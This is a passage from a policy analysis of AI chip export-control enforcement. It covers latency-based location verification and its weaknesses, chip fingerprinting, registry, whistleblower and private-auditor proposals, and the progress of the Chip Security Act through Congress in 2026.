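Brass and Aarne separate two problems, the narrower of which is to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. A single fast reply to one landmark server can be enough for this. Delaying the reply only hurts the owner, who then cannot prove that the chip is where it should be. For this reason, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes the round-trip time as one-sided evidence, which can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far away.

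Finding a chip that could be anywhere is much harder. Several servers time its replies, and software looks for the area where the circles around those servers overlap. An owner who delays some replies more than others can shift that area. In a 2010 study that Brass and Aarne cite, such attacks moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. Brass and Aarne therefore recommend adding the narrower check to chips as soon as possible and leaving the general problem to further research. In 2025, CNAS similarly called for software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China.

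The narrower check also needs fewer servers. Brass and Aarne estimate that a handful would cover each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need about one for each major city or subregion. Location is hardest to check near the border of a restricted country. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometers from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so the one-way delay between a chip in Gdansk and a local server could be no more than half a millisecond. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests supporting the timing with other network evidence in such places.

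The low precision helps owners, who may not want to reveal exactly where their data centers are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that reveals even less, in which the chip times the signals itself and reports only that it is in an allowed area. The chip would need to keep accurate time, whereas in the basic version only the server needs a clock.

### Other weaknesses

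The check depends on the chip's secret key, because anyone who copied it could move the chip and have another device answer from the approved location. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Nvidia's key is on the chip, and extracting it would take highly specialized tools. But *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in hand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also raises doubts about the H100's protection against a return to older firmware, and concludes that new chips may be needed.

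An attacker could also target the landmark servers. Research cited by Brass and Aarne found that controlling a third of them would let an attacker shift a chip's estimated position by about 700 kilometers. Servers inside China would give more precise results but would be easier for the Chinese government to reach, and the narrower check can work without them.

The most serious gap may be that the method works only when a chip is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) acknowledge in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that it gives little information about chips in shipment or in a warehouse. Much of the smuggling through Southeast Asia happens at this stage, before anyone has switched the chips on, so they would send no suspicious reply. BIS would have to notice that they had failed to report, which it could do only if it had a registry showing which chips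 should have reported. Chips can also be offline for ordinary reasons, so the implementation outline would have owners report when they resell or retire one.

### Whom the method would deter

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is trying to cheat. Brass and Aarne use three classes of adversary from *Secure, Governable Chips*, the 2024 CNAS report that Aarne co-wrote.

Minimally adversarial actors spend little on attacks and are very afraid of being caught. US technology companies are the main example. Even an insecure location check would probably deter them from cheating.

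Covertly adversarial actors will spend substantial sums but want to avoid being caught. Brass and Aarne cite international shell companies and companies with suspicious ties to hostile governments as examples. They expect the method to deter most of these actors, because a cheater would have to produce plausible replies every time, for every chip. A registry and more landmark servers near the main destinations would make cheating harder.

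Openly adversarial actors, such as hostile states and their intelligence agencies, have large resources and do not care whether anyone finds out. The method would raise their costs and might occasionally expose them, but it would not stop them.

The brokers and front companies behind most known smuggling fit the covert class best. The method would also have defeated the alleged trick in the Super Micro case, since a non-working replica with a copied label has no key and cannot sign a reply. These smugglers could still keep the chips offline until they reach China and never connect them to a landmark server. Deterrence therefore depends at least as much on how BIS responds to chips that fail to report as on how accurate the timing is.

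### Cost

Brass and Aarne estimated that the system would need several dozen servers at most and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They put each server at $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these figures extremely tentative. At those rates, 50 servers would cost between $475,000 and $1.45 million over four years, so the total could exceed $1 million.

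A later IAPS estimate, cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is much higher, at 100 to 500 new servers costing roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This may be partly because the later estimate assumes a denser network. AI Frontiers puts the number of servers needed for good accuracy worldwide at under 500, and the studies cited in the implementation outline used 80 in Europe and 450 in the United States to locate computers to within about 100 kilometers. Ruling out China takes less precision than that in most places. The estimated cost per server also rose about fourfold or more, which a denser network does not explain.

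Even the highest figure is small compared with the value of the chips. IAPS assumed a price of about $30,000 for an H200, so $12.5 million would buy around 420 of them. The time needed is less certain. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an estimate of two to four years.

### Tests since 2024

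Developers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. According to Transformer, they used the chips' existing ability to prove their identity and ran the landmark servers on Google's cloud service. This supports Brass and Aarne's view that the method needs no new hardware, and suggests that regulators could rent servers instead of installing their own. The demonstration does not show how often a worldwide network would raise false alarms or how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

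Nvidia has its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that the tool covered more than 100,000 data center chips and that the company would require non-US "neoclouds", which specialize in renting out AI chips, to use it. This is evidence that location checks are practical at scale, but not that checks based on signal delays are, because the announcement does not mention them.

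Two other researchers, Tee and Happel, address the problem of stolen keys by replacing the key with a hardware fingerprint, a pattern that comes from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its responses to many starting numbers. A landmark server could later send one of those numbers and compare the chip's response with the record. In a test on 24 H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run, and every time when it used the better of two runs.

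This method is promising for identifying chips but not yet for measuring their distance. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a signal can travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber and back in 10 milliseconds, about 0.3% of that time. If the running time varied by that much, or if someone sped up the program by that much, the chip could be 1,000 kilometers farther away without the server detecting it. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem. They also have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips age, move or change temperature, or that no one can simulate the fingerprints.

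*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also combines a fingerprint with timing, for rented chips that give the customer no access to a secret key. Its method located a chip to within 79 kilometers where landmark servers were dense, and within 298 kilometers where the nearest one was farther away.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published by CSET in October 2026, is the broadest outside assessment. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reviewed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Feldgoise summarized the findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different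 assumptions, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing.

That result is strong evidence that timing is the cheaper of the two methods, because it did not depend on any one set of assumptions. It is weaker evidence of how much smuggling timing would prevent. Feldgoise said that timing has serious limitations and that its deterrent effect is unknowable. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

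Avellar and Grunewald of IAPS reach a similar conclusion. They rate both timing and on-site inspections as highly effective, but inspections as far more intrusive. They would use timing as a continuous first check on all chips, and save inspections for high-risk exports and for chips whose replies look wrong.

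## Enforcement proposals and what governments did with them

Location verification can show BIS where a chip is, but BIS also needs a record of where the chip should be, and staff to follow up when the two don't match. IAPS researchers have proposed several ways to provide these records, funding and staff.

### A chip registry and a larger budget

Grunewald and Aird recommended six measures in 2023 and had high confidence in two of them: a chip registry and more money for BIS.

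The registry would be a central record of who owns each controlled chip and where it should be. Anyone who exported a chip, or passed it on abroad, would have to give BIS the chip's model and serial number, its end user and the facility meant to house it. BIS introduced a similar reporting requirement for some high-performance computers in 1996 but no longer uses it.

A registry is not much use on its own, because a smuggler can report a false address. BIS would therefore pick chips at random and either visit them or have their owners mail them in at short notice. Grunewald and Aird calculated that if there were a million controlled chips abroad, checking 500 would be enough to establish with 90 percent confidence that nobody had smuggled 10,000 or more. This looks cautious, because if 10,000 of the million were missing, a random sample of 500 would have a better than 99 percent chance of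 including one of them, and a sample of about 230 would have a 90 percent chance.

Grunewald and Aird expected each exporting company to need about one full-time employee for the work, since large vendors already track their sales. BIS would pay $10 million to $12 million a year for the registry and the inspections, mostly for staff. The system would fail if BIS did not punish owners who could not present a chip for inspection. It would also miss chips that smugglers buy inside the United States and ship straight to China, because there would be no official export to record. Grunewald and Aird were unsure whether BIS has the authority to require reports of domestic sales.

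They recommended raising BIS's budget by about $50 million to pay for measures like these and for more analysts, inspections and data tools. The fiscal 2023 budget was $191 million, including $36 million for a program that polices imports.

They expected the six measures together to cut the chance of large-scale smuggling in 2025 (more than 25,000 chips) from one in five to one in twenty or less. The one-in-five estimate was far too low, so the one-in-twenty figure is not a reliable guide to what the measures would achieve today.

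### Rewards for whistleblowers

Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, argues for paying employees of distributors and data centers to report diversions, which they may know about long before an inspector arrives. The proposal is modeled on a program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. In one case, three people shared $83 million after their reports led to a $415 million settlement with the brokerage Merrill Lynch.

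A whistleblower would report to BIS confidentially and receive 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty. The maximum civil penalty is twice the deal's value, so a whistleblower who reported a $100 million deal could receive between $20 million and $60 million. Violators' penalties would go into a fund that covers both the rewards and the staff who review the reports.

Inside information, such as an employee's emails or testimony, could also help BIS show that a company knew what it was doing. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of such knowledge.

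A fund that depends on penalties might struggle to get started, but Grunewald thinks existing penalties would be enough. Since 1996, the median yearly total has been $13 million, adjusted for inflation. People might also file false or exaggerated reports. The SEC limits this by taking reports under oath and banning anyone who files frivolous ones.

Foreign violators are a harder problem because many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, where BIS may be unable to collect the penalties that rewards depend on. Grunewald replies that many of the other companies involved, including Super Micro and TSMC, are large and have US operations. The program would therefore work best where an employee of a large company can see what is happening, and would do less about brokers who deal only with one another.

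### Private auditors

BIS carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a working paper with Onni Aarne, proposes that private companies do much of the checking for AI chips:

1. BIS accredits audit firms, which could be large accounting firms, established inspection companies or new specialists.
2. A company that imports AI chips hires one of them, and BIS approves the firm's audit plan.
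3. The auditor visits data centers at random, counts the servers and examines a few of them closely. It can also develop cheaper methods.
4. If the auditor finds signs of diversion, it reports them to BIS.

BIS could make audits a condition of export licenses, or waive the license requirement for buyers who hire an auditor. The waiver would give honest buyers something in return for the expense of the audit.

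Grunewald and Aarne estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost importers about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit to a foreign data center, but even ten times as much would be only 0.05 percent of the price.

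The detection rate depends more on how the chips are distributed across sites. Inspectors who made 420 visits in six months, choosing at random among equally large sites, would have a 95 percent chance of reaching any particular site only if there were at most about 140 sites, with some 7,000 chips each. Grunewald and Aarne would visit larger sites more often, which makes sense for checking the average chip but leaves small sites with less scrutiny.

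The importer chooses and pays the firm that inspects it, which creates a conflict of interest. An auditor that reports a client to BIS may lose the client, and a dishonest importer will look for a lenient auditor. The proposal relies on BIS to counter this by controlling accreditation and audit plans. BIS could also penalize an auditor that failed to carry out its plan.

These safeguards should work against an auditor that skips visits, but they are weaker against one that makes every visit and inspects carelessly, because its reports would resemble those of an honest auditor with honest clients. BIS could repeat a sample of the audits itself, but that would use some of the staff time the proposal is meant to save. Grunewald and Aarne estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 people to run the program.

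### Checks on location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald combine several of these ideas in their 2026 report. They distinguish three questions: where a chip is, who has it and what it is being used for.

| Question | Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | On-site inspection | Takes a lot of money and labor |
| Location | Video inspection | The owner could stage the scene or fake the video with AI |
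| Location | Timing a chip's replies | Gives little information before the chip is in use |
| User | Automated search of company records for hidden links to barred buyers | Works before a sale but cannot monitor the buyer afterward |
| Use | Comparing the declared use with the customer's known business | Does not show what the chip is computing |

BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could carry out these checks, though no accreditation system existed in mid-2026. Avellar and Grunewald favor methods that private companies can run, because BIS has too few staff and outdated technology.

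They recommend combining the checks so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses. An exporter would screen the buyer and its declared use before the sale. Once the chip was running, timing measurements would be used to check its location, supported by video calls or visits. BIS would still have to investigate and punish any violation.

The check on use is the weakest of the three. A company with a real cloud business could pass it and still rent chips to a barred customer. If Congress or BIS regulated cloud access more broadly, cloud companies could run the same check on their own customers, but it would have the same limitation.

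### The AI Action Plan, the budget and a whistleblower bill

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Commerce Department and two White House offices to explore using new or existing chip features to verify that advanced AI chips are not in countries of concern. This put location verification into federal policy but did not require chipmakers to do anything.

The administration later asked Congress for a much larger increase in BIS's budget than IAPS had proposed. It requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Avellar and Grunewald. BIS's budget was $191 million in fiscal 2023, and Grunewald still gave that figure in June 2025. The increase of roughly $260 million would be five times what Grunewald and Aird had recommended. It is only a request, however, and Avellar and Grunewald think that even the full amount would not close the gap between BIS's resources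 and its responsibilities.

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a whistleblower bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in April 2025. It has the features that Grunewald described two months later, including rewards of 10 to 30 percent and a fund financed by penalties. It is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in late 2026 to attach to the annual defense bill.

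### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, one of those three bills, in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026 that gives the department and chipmakers more time and choice.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the committee's text and compares its deadlines with the original ones.

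| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Companies must report signs of diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | Final rule within one year of enactment |
| The Commerce Department must assess stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
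| The department acts on that assessment | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

Under the new schedule, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment, if at all. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, but gives no evidence.

The committee also changed which verification methods are permitted, which matters at least as much. The original bill required location verification for each chip. The committee's version accepts any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that allows reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", expressly including periodic on-site audits or inventories. The Commerce Department would decide which methods count, and one could be enough, so a chipmaker might comply through audits alone, without using signals to check where its chips are.

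Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Grunewald and Aarne also treat random visits as the basic standard. The Commerce Department could require unannounced visits in its rules, but the quoted text does not oblige it to.

The bill would also let the department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. The record would be close to the registry IAPS proposed in 2023, but optional.

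The bill was close to passage in early December 2026 but was not yet law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that Senate leaders would add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. By late August it was in the Senate's version. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that three conservative groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation, then urged House leaders to accept it.

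On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and that Scott's was the last approval needed. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, so the deadlines and methods could still differ from the committee's version. The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

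### The dispute over tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The bill's supporters had said since its introduction that the technology already existed.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, says that Nvidia privately agreed with supporters that chip tracking is feasible. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

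Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed his account, but Nvidia's own actions make it more believable. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported a new Nvidia requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence, which is meant to combat smuggling and diversion. If Nvidia can impose this on its customers, it can hardly argue that all tracking is infeasible. It could still argue that tracking a customer who cheats is much harder than tracking one who cooperates.

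The trade group's objection also applies less to the committee's version than to the original, because auditors can visit a data center and count servers without new technology, and the first requirement covers only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. This flexibility makes the bill easier to defend as practical, but it also makes the bill weaker as a location check.

Cost does not look like a serious obstacle for the simpler methods. The auditors' proposal would cost an estimated $2.50 per chip per year, and landmark servers would also be cheap relative to the chips. Neither estimate includes what chipmakers might spend on redesigning hardware, which the stronger mechanisms could require.

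The effect on foreign customers' trust is harder to measure. In August 2025, Nvidia argued publicly that backdoors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would help hackers and damage confidence in US technology. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to ask about suspected backdoors in the H20. The bill mainly requires verification, and a mechanism can provide that without being able to turn a chip off. A timing check can also be limited to showing that a chip is outside China. Buyers may still dislike any feature that US law forces into their hardware, so some may prefer audits.

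The two sides now disagree less about whether smuggling happens. Nvidia had previously denied that its chips were being diverted, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

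### Evidence of IAPS's influence

Several policies resemble IAPS proposals, but resemblance is weak evidence of influence when other groups were promoting the same ideas. A citation or an official's account of where an idea came from would be much stronger evidence, but none of the connections below is supported by either.

| Government action | Closest IAPS proposal | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower bill, April 2025 | Article, June 2025 | The bill came first |
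| Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Location verification report, April 2024 | Matching idea, introduced later |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Location verification report, April 2024 | Matching idea, adopted later |
| Optional chip records in the committee's bill, March 2026 | Chip registry, October 2023 | Partly matching idea, introduced later |
| BIS budget request for fiscal 2027 | Increase of about $50 million, October 2023 | Same direction, but a much larger amount |
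| New license requirements, November 2026 | Licenses for key third countries, October 2023 | Similar measure, adopted three years later |

The article on whistleblowers supports a bill that senators had already proposed, so any influence would have run from the senators to the article. A larger budget for BIS had also been proposed before. Grunewald and Aird cite a 2022 proposal by Allen and colleagues to give BIS another $44.6 million a year.

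The license requirements in BIS's November 2026 rule cover five countries, four of which (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) were on IAPS's 2023 list of the ten places that smugglers were most likely to use. But these are well-known trading hubs, and press reports and prosecutors had since linked several of them to smuggling. The US government was also moving towards such requirements before IAPS published its list. By August 2023, it had told Nvidia that it would restrict sales to some customers in the Middle East.

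The case for influence is strongest for location verification, because Brass and Aarne published a detailed method a year before the Chip Security Act and 15 months before the AI Action Plan. This timing shows only that lawmakers could have used the report. The committee decided to accept audits as well as signals before Avellar and Grunewald recommended combining the two, so their 2026 report cannot explain that decision. None of these policies matches Grunewald and Aarne's proposal for an accredited profession of private auditors. The committee's bill would allow on-site audits, but the quoted provisions do not create such a profession.
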